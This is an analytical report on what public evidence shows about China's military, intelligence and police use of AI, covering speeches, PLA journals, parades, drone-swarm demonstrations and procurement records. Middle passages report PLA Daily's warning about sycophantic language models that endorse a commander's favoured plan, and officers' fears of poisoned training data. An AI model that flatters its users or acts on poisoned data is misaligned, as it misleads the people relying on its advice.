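# China's Use of AI for National Security: The Evidence and What Governments Do With It

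## What is claimed, and what would count as evidence

China's leaders want their armed forces and police to use artificial intelligence, and have said so in speeches and policy documents. American officials, researchers and AI companies often go further, describing China as applying AI aggressively to its military, intelligence work and policing. They use this claim to argue for limits on chip exports, lighter regulation at home and closer ties between governments and AI firms. There is much less public information about what China has built, and even less about whether it works.

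In February 2026 Lt. Gen. Joshua Rudd, then President Trump's nominee to lead the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, made a typical version of the claim. He told Congress in writing that China was "aggressively" seeking advanced AI chips to "accelerate its development of AI-enhanced weapons" (Chalfant, 2026, *NSA pick warns of China pursuing AI chips for weapons*). The Director of National Intelligence made a broader claim to a House committee on 19 March, calling China the most capable competitor in AI and saying that it aims to displace the United States as world leader by 2030 (Gabbard, 2026, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*). On 20 November the chairmen of two House committees, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, warned about Chinese AI models inside American companies. They wrote in a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and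 the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party that the developers of such models increasingly "answer to Beijing".

In a June 2025 paper, Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh found little evidence that Beijing was directing a national push towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most mental work. He argued that the story of a race served Western corporate interests. Kyle Chan of the research organisation RAND came to similar conclusions in February 2026. But Ó hÉigeartaigh also conceded that he could not see into China's defence sector, according to the summary in *PLA Daily Translation*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He and Rudd could therefore both be right, because a country can put AI into its weapons without trying to build a general intelligence.

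### Five claims in one

Anyone who calls China aggressive in its use of AI for security is making at least five claims: that China intends to use AI this way, that it puts serious effort into doing so, that it has working systems in service, that these systems give it an advantage, and that it does all this faster or with fewer limits than other countries. The evidence for these claims varies widely in quality.

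The intention is hardly in dispute. *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military* (Varma, 2026) reported that on 30 July 2026 Xi Jinping, who heads both the Communist Party and the military's high command, told a Politburo study session that the armed forces should make more use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and gradually build an "intelligent military system". Gabbard's remark about 2030 is also a claim about intention, and it concerns AI in general rather than weapons.

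Rudd's statement is mainly about effort. Mulvenon's *Statement before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee* (2025) likewise goes from the Chinese military's use of AI to what that use implies for American controls on AI chips. The link between military use and chip controls needs separate evidence, because the same processors can train a chatbot or a weather model, and one cannot tell a buyer's purpose from the hardware.

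Claims about systems in service tend to be vaguer. At a hearing of US intelligence chiefs, one official warned that China was already integrating AI into uncrewed systems, decision support (software that gathers and analyses data to help a commander decide), surveillance and cyber operations, according to New Kerala, an Indian news site. "Integrating" could mean a trial in one brigade or standard equipment across a whole service. *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* essay by three researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is more specific. According to The Decoder's account of the essay, *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, Chinese officers and soldiers already use AI to simulate battlefields and model an enemy's behaviour. Both uses are preparation for war, and a classroom simulator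 is very different from software that picks targets. The AI section of the annual threat assessment that Gabbard was presenting, by the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026), names no Chinese military system in service. It notes that AI has influenced targeting in recent conflicts but doesn't name the countries that used it.

Advantage is even harder to establish, because soldiers can use a system every day and still get bad advice from it. In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, Takagi (2025), a colonel on Japan's Joint Staff, raised the possibility that China's military expects more of AI than it can deliver. If so, heavy spending and wide deployment would be signs of enthusiasm rather than strength.

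"Aggressively" implies a comparison, so it needs evidence about both sides. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won’t Be Won by the Best Model* bluntly claims that China can put its technology sector to work for its military "tomorrow", while the United States "has to pass a bill first". But the American military is moving quickly. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a strategy based on the idea that speed wins and that moving too slowly is now the greater risk. He told senators on 30 April, "We absolutely have to stay ahead," according to Lee (2026), *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI*. American forces have also used AI to help plan their air campaign against Iran, according to InternetUA's *Китайські військові теоретики окреслили роль ШІ у війнах майбутнього* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting.

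Chinese officials present themselves as the careful side. In March 2026 a reporter asked the defence ministry's spokesman, Jiang Bin, about reports that the US Department of War had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI. He answered that people must keep control of all weapons that use AI, according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). His answer is weak evidence of what Chinese units do, and American officials' worries are also weak evidence that China has fewer limits. Establishing whether it has fewer limits than the United States would require comparable facts from both countries, such as how long a system takes to go from request to service, or who must give approval before a weapon fires.

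The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026), a Washington think tank, argued for judging the risk by what Chinese systems can do, and not only by how far they trail American ones. That is sensible for a defender, but it does not show that the Chinese state is the one using them. The House chairmen cite a run of breaches at South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026. The attacker reportedly used a Chinese-made hacking tool running on a model from the Chinese firm DeepSeek, but the tool's origin does not identify the attacker.

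### The Chinese bodies involved

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, answers to the Communist Party. Chinese doctrine divides the PLA's modernisation into three overlapping phases: mechanization, informatization and intelligentization (CSET, *China's Military AI Roadblocks*). Informatization means using information technology for command, precision strikes and operations in space and cyberspace. Intelligentization is the PLA's word for building AI into weapons, command, intelligence and logistics. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop et al., 2026) describes it as one of Xi's top priorities and as essential to the PLA's ambition of matching or exceeding the US military by mid-century. The word could refer to a text assistant for staff officers or a swarm of armed drones, so its appearance in a document is weak evidence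 of any particular capability.

Within the PLA, the Cyberspace Force handles operations in computer networks. It dates from a reorganisation in 2024.

Two civilian ministries do the rest of the state's security work. The Ministry of State Security gathers intelligence abroad and hunts spies at home. Its minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in April 2026 that military AI was becoming a key front in the rivalry between great powers, according to MLex's *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry* (2026). In September he warned that hostile use of AI could endanger China's political and ideological security, according to Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026). Both statements concern threats to China, and neither describes how his own officers use AI. The Ministry of Public Security runs the police. OODA Loop's *China’s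 State Council Issues Strategic Guidance on AI* interprets the cabinet's "AI+" plan of August 2025 as calling for AI in surveillance and law enforcement to consolidate national security.

There are two main kinds of supplier. Large state-owned defence groups, such as the weapons maker Norinco and the electronics group CETC, build much of the PLA's equipment. Commercial firms build the best-known AI models, and CNAS counts seven leading developers: Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu. The two are linked by military-civil fusion, China's policy of drawing civilian firms and universities into defence work. The Takshashila Institution's *What’s so Intelligent About China’s Warfare?* (2026), a primer from an Indian think tank, treats this policy as the principle on which the whole defence sector operates. CNAS goes further, saying that the Party "collapses the boundaries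 between state, military, and private sector" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2026). That may be a fair description of what the Party could demand of a company, but a contract, a witness or a document is needed to show that a particular company has done a particular job for the PLA.

Open-weight models make this harder to judge. An AI model consists largely of numerical values that its developer sets by training. The developer of an open-weight model publishes those values for anyone to download, as Smalley (2026) explains in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. Users can then run the model on their own machines. A PLA unit could therefore use DeepSeek's model without the company's knowledge or a contract with it, and could do the same with an American open-weight model. The PLA's use of a model does not, then, prove that the developer helped.

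Evidence about one use or kind of AI may also be little help in judging another. Military uses include steering drones and advising commanders. An intelligence service might want to translate intercepted messages or break into foreign networks, while police forces match faces on camera and search social media for dissent. Face matching uses image recognition, an older kind of AI that is trained on labelled pictures to do one narrow job and can run on modest hardware. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, produce text and computer code on request, and training them takes large numbers of advanced chips. Cameras on a street in Xinjiang are therefore good evidence about policing, but almost no evidence of whether the PLA has a language model that can plan an attack, or whether chip controls would stop it from getting one.

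### From aim to effect

Evidence about a system can show that it has reached one of five steps. Suppose, for example, that a Chinese fleet headquarters wants software that reads satellite pictures and flags foreign warships leaving port.

1. The navy states an aim. An admiral writes in a military journal that AI should track foreign fleets. Speeches, plans and journals can show this step, and they show what the institution wants or wants others to believe.
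2. A unit requests a system. It publishes a request for proposal (RFP), a notice that describes the ship-spotting software and invites bids. Now there is a buyer with a particular need. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China’s Military AI Wish List*, read thousands of such notices as a guide to the PLA's priorities and ambitions.
3. The buyer awards a contract. A contract award notice names a software company in, say, Wuhan, and perhaps a price. Somebody has committed money, though the company may still deliver late, or deliver something that fails its tests.
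4. The fleet fields the system. Watch officers have the software on their screens and use it on ordinary shifts. An outsider would need a leaked manual, a photograph from inside a command post, an intelligence source, or the logs of an AI company whose service the officers were using.
5. The system works in use. It finds ships that human analysts would have missed, through cloud and despite decoys, without burying the officers in false alarms, and the fleet acts sooner as a result. Test records or a war could show this. The PLA has little recent combat experience, so outsiders have almost no battlefield record to examine.

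Research papers and patents are hard to place in this sequence. They are evidence of whether Chinese engineers could build the software, but a university team may publish a method for detecting ships years before any navy asks for one. Outsiders have the best chance of measuring effects in policing, because they can compare many cities that bought a technology at different times.

Readers can easily mistake a request for evidence of use. For example, a PLA notice of 10 July 2026 specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, a closed network for practising attacks and defence, and asked that the model support "intelligent attack". The House committees that found the notice did not identify any live operation in which the PLA had used the model, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026). A headline saying that the Chinese military "uses DeepSeek for cyberattacks"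 would claim an effect without first establishing that there was a contract or that the model was fielded.

### What secrecy does to the evidence

A secret project may also leave no public trace of its early steps. If the fleet's software were sensitive enough, the order would go privately to a trusted state-owned supplier, and outsiders might see only the finished system, or nothing at all. Bloomberg's reporters, as summarised by InternetUA, said that Beijing obviously prioritises AI but keeps its military programmes extremely secret. The material that does reach outsiders is skewed towards purchases too routine to classify and equipment the PLA wanted people to see. Experts told Euronews, in *‘AI is the key to global power status’* (2026), that the true extent of China's military AI remained unclear despite public displays of drones and robot dogs.

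Lim (2026) had the same difficulty reading the PLA's own newspaper for *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, published in War on the Rocks. "Silence is not proof that the institution has failed to recognize a problem," he wrote; it shows only what the institution allows itself to state. The same caution applies to evidence about weapons. How much an absence of evidence should count depends on how likely outsiders were to see something if it was there.

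To illustrate the difference with made-up numbers, suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a secret targeting program is in service, and a 10 per cent chance that outsiders would spot it if it were. If she searches and finds nothing, her estimate should fall only to about 47 per cent. Now suppose she also starts at 50 per cent on whether a city's police have put up thousands of face-recognition cameras, which outsiders would have a 95 per cent chance of noticing. If she finds no sign of them, her estimate should fall to about 5 per cent.

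Neither search gives her a reason to raise her estimate. Secrecy might explain why proof of a fielded system is missing, but it can't replace that proof. Officials may hold better evidence than they publish. The House chairmen drew on classified briefings and attached a classified annex to their report, so a reader without a clearance can check only part of the case.

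## What China says and shows: official texts, military journals and public displays

The Chinese state decides what outsiders can see of its plans, its leader's speeches and its television broadcasts. It also controls most of the military journals, including those in which officers complain about poor data and unreliable software. All this material is evidence of China's stated aims, and some of it is good evidence. Journalists and officials also cite it as proof that systems are in service, but it is much weaker evidence of that.

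### Plans and speeches

The usual starting point is the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), which sets out the AI goals of the State Council, China's cabinet, for the period to 2030. It is probably the source of the date in Gabbard's testimony, since the cabinet wanted China to be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Most of the plan is about the economy and public services such as schools and hospitals. The section on military-civil fusion is one paragraph long. In it, the cabinet asked for AI to support command and decision-making, wargaming and defence equipment. It wanted civilian researchers to take on defence projects, and universities, companies and arms makers to be in regular contact. It also wanted defence technology to be put to civilian use.

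The paragraph on public security is more concrete. The cabinet wanted video analysis, biometric identification and "intelligent security and police products" for criminal investigations, counter-terrorism and neighbourhood management. The paragraph also covers food safety and earthquake warnings. Elsewhere, the cabinet predicted that AI would promptly detect "group cognition and psychological changes" and so help keep society stable.

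Local governments then wrote plans of their own. Tianjin drafted an action plan for military-civil fusion in intelligent technologies, partly to meet the national plan's requirements, according to CSET's translation. This is some evidence that the national plan affected local policy, though it doesn't show that Tianjin carried out its own plan.

Two years later the government explained its defence policy to foreign readers in *China's National Defense in the New Era* (2019), a white paper from the State Council Information Office. In it, the government said that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon" and promised to speed up the building of an intelligent military. The Jamestown Foundation's *The Chinese Military Reforms and Transforms in the "New Era"* pointed out that the 2015 edition had already described the world's weapons as becoming more intelligent and unmanned. The 2019 paper also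 admitted that the PLA had not finished mechanizing and "still lags far behind the world's leading militaries". This admission calls for as much caution as a boast would, because the same paper promises that China will never seek hegemony, and a military that lags is less alarming to its neighbours.

Xi said less about AI in his remarks to the Politburo on 30 July 2026 than the headlines suggested. The official English version, Xinhua's *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026), covers AI in one sentence, which includes the call for unmanned technologies and an "intelligent military system" quoted earlier, along with further work on the military's information network. Xi named no weapon or sum of money, and the only deadline he mentioned, the PLA's centenary in 2027, applies to modernization in general. Much of the rest concerns loyalty to the Party, corruption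 and the supervision of major projects. Xinhua's Chinese text puts loyalty and corruption before combat power and AI, while the English version reverses the order. Xi also called for rigorous testing under combat conditions, which suggests he did not want to rely on suppliers' claims alone.

The sentence carries more weight as one of a series of similar statements. Xi told the PLA to speed up intelligentization at the 2017 Party congress. In 2022 he called for faster development of "unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities", according to Oxford Analytica, a consultancy. He asked another Politburo session for a "smart system" to guard the borders, as Wang reported in *Xi Jinping calls for hi-tech 'smart system' to boost China's border defence*. In April 2025 he devoted a whole session to AI, mainly to self-reliance and civilian applications, as the title of Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective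 Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) suggests. Nine years of such statements are strong evidence of a settled aim, but they don't show how much progress the PLA has made, because it has never published an official account of how it would fight an intelligentized war. CSET considers the definition of the term "purposefully vague", so outsiders have no schedule to check the PLA against.

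### The National Intelligence Law

Claims about Chinese companies often rest on the National Intelligence Law, which China's legislature passed in June 2017. Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn of it. Article 14 allows intelligence bodies, which include military intelligence and the state security and police services, to ask for this help. Anyone who obstructs these bodies can face up to 15 days in detention, or prosecution if the obstruction amounts to a crime.

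American officials have generally taken Article 7 to mean that Beijing can make any Chinese company hand over data or build in secret access. Lawyers at the Beijing firm Zhong Lun rejected this reading in 2018, in a declaration that the telecoms company Huawei submitted to the US Federal Communications Commission. They argued that the duty covers only lawful requests, and that Chinese law lets no agency order a manufacturer to plant a backdoor. Article 8 partly supports them, since it requires intelligence bodies to respect the lawful rights of individuals and organisations. Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law at George Washington University, replied in 2019 that the wording of statutes is a poor guide to what a Chinese company could refuse. Chinese courts answer to the Party, and officials can pressure a company through licences and state contracts without citing any law.

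Clarke's argument is more convincing, but it also makes Article 7 less useful as evidence. If Beijing could pressure a company without the law, the law does little to show that it has done so. Article 7 also covers less than people tend to assume. A request for a chatbot user's messages could count as intelligence work, but the article does not create a general duty to write targeting software for the army. A PLA unit that wanted such software could buy it or adapt an open-weight model.

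### Doubts in the PLA's own journals

Chinese officers and engineers are often more pessimistic about their military's AI than the Americans who worry about it. Sam Bresnick of CSET read 130 Chinese-language journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022, focusing on the 59 that discussed obstacles. People affiliated with the PLA wrote 20 of these, and defence industry researchers wrote 16. Most of the writers thought the United States was ahead. One group at Tsinghua University described Chinese military AI as "still in its infancy", which Bresnick suspected was an overstatement.

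The complaints about data are the most convincing because they are specific. Authors at the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that some military data is kept on paper and seldom entered into a computer. Others noted that China has not fought a war in over four decades, and feared that exercises are a poor substitute because a system that learns from them may behave differently in combat. Some authors doubted that sensors could reliably tell warships from civilian ships in crowded waters, which would be a serious problem for the ship-spotting software imagined earlier. Several also worried that military networks could not carry enough drone video for real-time analysis.

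Many of them also distrusted the software itself, for many of the same reasons American officers do. They worried that commanders would get recommendations nobody could explain, or that an enemy would slip false examples into the training data. Some feared that unreliable systems could hit friendly troops, kill civilians or set off an escalation neither side wanted.

These articles are four to six years old. Nearly all of them predate the American chip controls of October 2022 and the spread of chatbots, so their complaints that AI cannot handle abstract concepts are out of date. A shortage of combat data is harder to fix. Open criticism of the PLA can damage a career, so when an author recommended developing some technology, Bresnick took it as a sign that the PLA lacked it. That is reasonable, but people also recommend spending for other reasons. One of the bleakest accounts of Chinese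 sensors came from the vice chairman of the sensor industry's alliance, who then asked for an industrial policy to fund sensor companies.

More recent doubts concern language models. On 9 June 2026 the PLA's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, warned of a "severe threat" from models that flatter their users, according to *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026). Such a model endorses the plan a commander already favours and plays down the alternatives. The *PLA Daily* article treated generative AI as already moving quickly into command, intelligence assessment and wargaming. This hints that the tools are in use, but the remark is too general to show which units have them.

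Two articles in the August 2026 issue of *China Military Science*, a leading PLA journal, were more hopeful. In the first, Maj. Gen. Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads a PLA engineering university, wanted algorithms to devise the best plans and AI to automate decisions in real time, according to InternetUA's summary. He wrote that this would require the PLA to collect huge amounts of battlefield data, which Bresnick's authors had said it was short of. In the second, scholars from Zhu's university and the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) proposed using algorithms to help commanders process information and draw up plans. Automating decisions is very different from supporting them, but the summary is in Ukrainian and based on Bloomberg's English, so its exact verbs are weak evidence for that distinction. Both articles are about what the PLA should do, though its purchase requests also include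 decision support of the kind proposed in the second.

### Commanders and machines

The PLA's public position that human commanders make the final decision has hardly changed. Lim searched more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles from January 2018 to June 2026 for combinations of keywords. Articles asserting that a human commander has final authority over operations using AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. All articles on AI rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same period, so the share making this assertion grew from about 4.7 per cent to 6.1 per cent. Lim notes that the newspaper prints nothing without authorisation, so the counts show a position the PLA has committed itself to, but not whether individual officers believe it.

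Xi, meanwhile, has been removing commanders. On 24 January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, the body that runs the PLA, and Liu Zhenli, its chief of joint staff. Of the six men Xi appointed to the commission in 2022, only one remained, a discipline inspector who had never commanded troops. Lim argues that the purges and the turn to AI both stem from Xi's distrust of his officers, and that Xi hopes machines will make up for the officers' shortcomings.

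Distrust would plausibly drive adoption. A leader who suspects that his generals are incompetent or lying to him will like the idea of software that builds its picture of the battlefield directly from sensor data and checks their plans. An inexperienced staff could also rely on it for options that veterans would have thought of themselves.

The same distrust can keep the software from being very useful. Its main benefit is speed, and a brigade commander who gets good advice in ten seconds gains little if he must then wait an hour for permission to follow it. Bresnick wrote in an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, that the PLA's centralised decision-making may limit what it gets from decision support systems. Officers who expect punishment for a failed exercise also have a reason to report a success, and a model trained on their reports will learn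 from false results. Fabricated data was one of the themes Lim searched for in *PLA Daily*. A model that flattered the commander would be especially dangerous in such a headquarters, because the staff would be afraid to contradict it when it agreed with him.

Lim's explanation of why Xi wants AI is less well supported than his counts. *PLA Daily*'s coverage was growing long before Zhang's fall, and governments that trust their generals are buying military AI too. Xi's distrust of his generals may do more to explain which systems he prefers, and who is allowed to use them, than why he wants them.

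### Parades, vehicles and drone swarms

On 3 September 2025 China marked the 80th anniversary of the end of the Second World War with a parade through central Beijing. It included uncrewed combat aircraft, large uncrewed submarines and four-legged ground robots that state media called "robot wolves". Trucks carried many of these machines past the stands. Viewers could count them, and specialists could estimate their size from photographs and guess at their range and payload. The broadcast did not show whether a submarine could navigate across a strait, or even whether a particular hull was a finished weapon or a mock-up.

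Public displays can show hardware, but military AI is "mostly intangible", as a researcher told a US commission in CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition* (2024), and its most important part can't be filmed.

The claim that the P60, a vehicle linked to the arms maker Norinco, runs on DeepSeek grew as it was repeated. In October 2025, *Robot dogs and AI drone swarms* (Baptista and Potkin, 2025) described the P60 as a Norinco vehicle, powered by DeepSeek, that could carry out combat-support operations autonomously at 50 kilometres per hour. Party officials had promoted it as an early example of DeepSeek's military use. But according to Asia Times, the DeepSeek claim came from Landship Information Technology, a private company that supplies self-driving software. Landship announced on 27 February 2025 that it had put DeepSeek's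 model into the vehicle, and around the same time it published a white paper promoting such uses. The week before the announcement, the vehicle had been on Norinco's stand at an arms fair in Abu Dhabi under the name CS/VP16B.

A visitor to the fair could confirm that the vehicle existed and that Norinco was showing it to foreign buyers. It is much less clear what DeepSeek's model did on board. Landship said it had combined the model with its own civilian self-driving software, which could have done all the steering. DeepSeek had released R1 on 20 January, only four weeks before the fair opened, which left little time for anything beyond a simple integration. Some of the work was also still only planned at the time of the announcement. The white paper's timetable set March 2025 for getting R1 to run on Huawei's vehicle computing platform and assist with decisions, and September for testing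 drones that used DeepSeek.

Reuters, which published the October story, cautioned that the extent to which China has deployed such systems is a state secret, and that it could not establish whether all the products in the documents it reviewed had been built. Army Recognition, a trade publication, was less careful. It drew on the same reporting for *Chinese army adopts DeepSeek to integrate AI into battlefield operations*, a headline that presents a supplier's announcement and a set of documents as a decision by the army. The vehicle's display at an export stand in Abu Dhabi is not evidence that the PLA has bought it.

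On 20 January 2026 the state broadcaster CCTV described a drone swarm test by NUDT and said that one soldier could control more than 200 fixed-wing drones launched from several vehicles, according to Asia Society (2026). A university researcher said that the drones negotiated with one another to divide up the work, and that an algorithm let them replan their routes when the testers jammed their signals. The footage showed researchers watching the status of multiple drones on a screen, according to Rediff's *One operator, 200 drones* (2026). DroneXL (2026), a trade site, nonetheless wrote that China had "just demonstrated mass coordination" on a scale that American systems had not publicly matched.

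CCTV also promoted a swarm system from the electronics group CETC. Each launch vehicle carries 48 drones and one command vehicle can manage 96, according to SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft*. CETC's engineers said the drones could finish a mission with "zero signal" and "entirely on their own without human controls", as quoted in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026). The institute gave this some weight because China's civilian drone sector has made similar claims, but those claims do not confirm CETC's, since all these developers want customers.

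The number of drones per operator is a poor measure of a swarm's intelligence. A handful of staff can run a light show with thousands of drones because a computer plans every flight path before take-off. A swarm that follows a prepared plan can look much like one that adapts to events. To tell them apart, an observer would need to know how many people were working off camera and what target information the drones had before launch. The observer would also want someone other than the developer to run the jamming, and a count of the drones that crashed or got lost. State television supplied none of this. It did show that Chinese institutions are working on launching and coordinating large groups of drones, and it named the university and the company involved.

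Translation can also mislead. In October 2026 the PLA's English-language site posted a video of an armoured infantry company holding an "autonomous coordinated training exercise" in the Gobi Desert, with new eight-wheeled fighting vehicles and drones (China Military Online's *New 8x8 Wheeled Armored Vehicles Engage in Combat Training* (2026)). "Autonomous" here probably means that the company organised the training itself, rather than that the vehicles drove themselves. The Chinese word, *zizhu*, can describe a machine that runs itself or people acting on their own initiative, and here it describes what the company did. The video is still evidence that ordinary units practise with drones alongside crewed vehicles.

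### Is it all propaganda?

Readers can dismiss the public displays almost entirely as propaganda, but not everything else in this section. CCTV had reason to broadcast a swarm test whether the drones were ready for war or had worked once on a calm day, so the broadcast alone should barely change anyone's estimate of China's capabilities. Beijing might also show its second-best equipment and hide the best, or play down its strength, as the 2019 white paper may have done.

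The usual reply is that internal debate and repeated budget priorities are harder to stage. That is a good reply about the debate, since the Dalian authors are unlikely to have hoped to impress or deceive a foreign audience by writing in Chinese that their navy keeps data on paper. More than three-quarters of the 59 articles did appear in journals run by the PLA, the defence industry or other state bodies, and some authors stood to gain funding by reporting problems. But censorship and caution usually remove criticism, so the published doubts may well be milder than those officers express in private.

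The official texts state priorities but contain hardly any budgets, and repeating a slogan for nine years does not show that the PLA has spent money on it. The 2017 plan includes large sums, such as a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan by 2030, but these are targets for the size of the industry, not for military spending. Evidence of whether the PLA funds these priorities has to come from what its units try to buy.

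## Purchase requests and contract awards

PLA units do much of their buying in public. A unit that wants drones, servers or translation software can post a notice online inviting companies to bid. Officers write these notices for suppliers and may get the wrong product if they describe their needs badly, so the notices deserve more trust than a parade or a television broadcast. The notices are the best public evidence of what the PLA wants from AI and whom it pays, but they seldom show what happened after delivery.

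### How researchers collect and sort the notices

The PLA's procurement website carries around 25,000 notices a day, according to *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, Jamestown Foundation, 2025). One purchase can produce several notices. A unit may first disclose that it intends to buy something, then publish an open tender or ask for price quotations. Once it has picked a supplier, it may publish an award notice with the winner's name, the names of up to three bidders and, in about three-quarters of cases, the price.

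Researchers at CSET gathered purchase requests and award notices from January 2023 to December 2024 and analysed them in two studies. They began with a long list of Chinese search terms, such as "neural network" and "target recognition". They then sorted the award notices by title using a second list of keywords, and separately used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini model to classify whether each purchase was related to AI. Where the two results disagreed, a person read the notice and decided. They sorted the requests in much the same way. They also used the model to translate the requests into English, and read many of them themselves, going back to the Chinese originals.

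CSET defined AI-related requests broadly, counting any notice that "may involve" AI-enabled systems, hardware that could run them, or the collection, processing or labelling of data. The title words that pointed to AI included "server", "software", "data" and "simulation". A server can be used for payroll as well as AI, so "9,000 AI-related requests" does not mean 9,000 AI systems. The method could also miss AI-related notices, since the words "equipment" and "monitoring" in a title counted against including it. The researchers checked samples of the model's output but published no error rate.

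### What the PLA asked for

*China's Military AI Wish List*, by Probasco and colleagues, draws on a collection of more than 9,000 requests. It focuses on command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting, and leaves most requests for robots, vehicles, chips and satellites to later papers. The researchers found no request for a major weapons system.

Many units wanted decision support. Some asked for software that would search news, social media and business data, map world events and predict unrest or political tension. Others wanted help with combat, and one request described a system for controlling more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Most of the targeting requests were for finding, identifying and tracking targets, rather than choosing or firing a weapon. A few units also wanted software to assess the damage after a strike.

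Naval problems came up often. Units wanted to combine readings from several sensors to track ships, much like the ship-spotting software imagined earlier. They also wanted AI to recognise submarines from sonar and help torpedoes home in on their targets. Much of the maritime work was more routine, such as forecasting fog and tides, mapping the salt content of seawater or recording the ocean's background noise. Oceanographers would want the same data, but it is also useful for hunting submarines, because temperature and salt affect how sound travels through water. Probasco and colleagues assumed a military or security purpose because the PLA was the buyer. That is reasonable, though a navy also needs fog forecasts in peacetime.

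The requests about space are harder to interpret. Units asked for algorithms that would work out a satellite's orbit, detect unusual behavior, or let satellites in low orbits watch those in higher ones. The notices were short, and the researchers could not always tell whether "algorithm" meant AI or ordinary orbital mechanics. The Chinese phrase for "target detection" is also the standard term for object detection in computer vision, so a notice with that phrase in its title may be for a camera rather than a weapon.

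Some requests for deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio, have a clearer purpose. One unit wanted an "intelligent deepfake system" that would collect video, sound, pictures and text in at least ten languages into a searchable library, then use the samples to replace people's faces in videos. Another request was for portable deepfake equipment for use in Tibet. Units also asked for software to detect deepfakes, which any military might want for its own protection. They also requested a language model that would study people's online activity so that the PLA could influence them.

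Most of the surveillance requests concerned the security of military bases, but some went well beyond basic physical security. One buyer wanted more than 1,000 cameras, including "wearable pinhole" models, along with over 250 drones and over 130 pairs of translation glasses. Another wanted enough storage for data on five million faces and five million vehicles, far more than a single base should need. A third asked for visitor terminals that could exchange information with a Ministry of Public Security police network in real time. Several units wanted to search phones and social media for signs of gambling or of software that bypasses China's internet controls. The researchers could not tell whether the people being monitored were soldiers, civilians or both.

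Budgets were mostly small and deadlines short, often three to six months. Probasco and colleagues took this to mean that the PLA was running many trials and expected little from each one. Short deadlines would also fit the purchase of finished commercial products, which would involve less experimenting. Many buyers required bidders to have been in business for at least three years, which excludes some of the youngest AI companies. Those companies' models could still be used, because an older firm can install an open-weight model for the customer.

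The researchers also saw an emphasis on countering American strengths at sea and in space. They did not count requests by use, because some notices were too vague to classify and others covered several tasks. That is a fair reason not to publish a misleading table, but it means the claim of emphasis is based on their impression from reading the notices. Nobody outside CSET can tell whether 50 or 500 requests concerned submarines. A rough count with a large "unclear" category would have helped.

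### Who won the contracts

Issuing a request takes a unit little effort, while an award commits it to paying a supplier. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examined 2,857 award notices from the same two years. In total, 3,789 organisations bid and 1,560 won at least one contract. The 2,090 notices that listed a price added up to $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each. Outside estimates put China's military spending at several hundred billion dollars a year. If it were $300 billion a year, the priced contracts would be less than 0.1% of spending over the two years.

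The sum means that the public notices cover a very small part of what the PLA buys. AI could still be important to the PLA, since software can be cheap and the most expensive programmes are probably secret.

Purchasing seems to have grown. The researchers counted 1,039 awards from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, a rise of 20 per cent (the study reports 16). The disclosed value rose by 12.5 per cent. They could not compare full years because they lacked a batch of notices from early 2023. Both figures would also rise if units published a larger share of their contracts.

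The researchers then credited subsidiaries' contracts to their parent organisations and looked closely at the 338 organisations with two or more awards. They sorted these into three groups: state-owned enterprises, research institutions and nontraditional vendors, meaning companies that do not describe themselves as state-owned.

| Group | Organisations with two or more awards | Disclosed value of contracts | Average contract |
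|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Research institutions | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

Eleven of the top fifteen contract winners were state-owned enterprises or research institutions with defence ties. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its institutes won 92 contracts and CETC won 90. Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an won 33, the most of any of the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities that work closely with the military.

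Nontraditional vendors made up 72 per cent of the 338 organisations and won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups. Most are small, and two-thirds opened after 2010, including 73 between 2015 and 2017. Only iFlytek Digital won 20 or more contracts. It sells speech and translation software and also won a contract for a decision support system.

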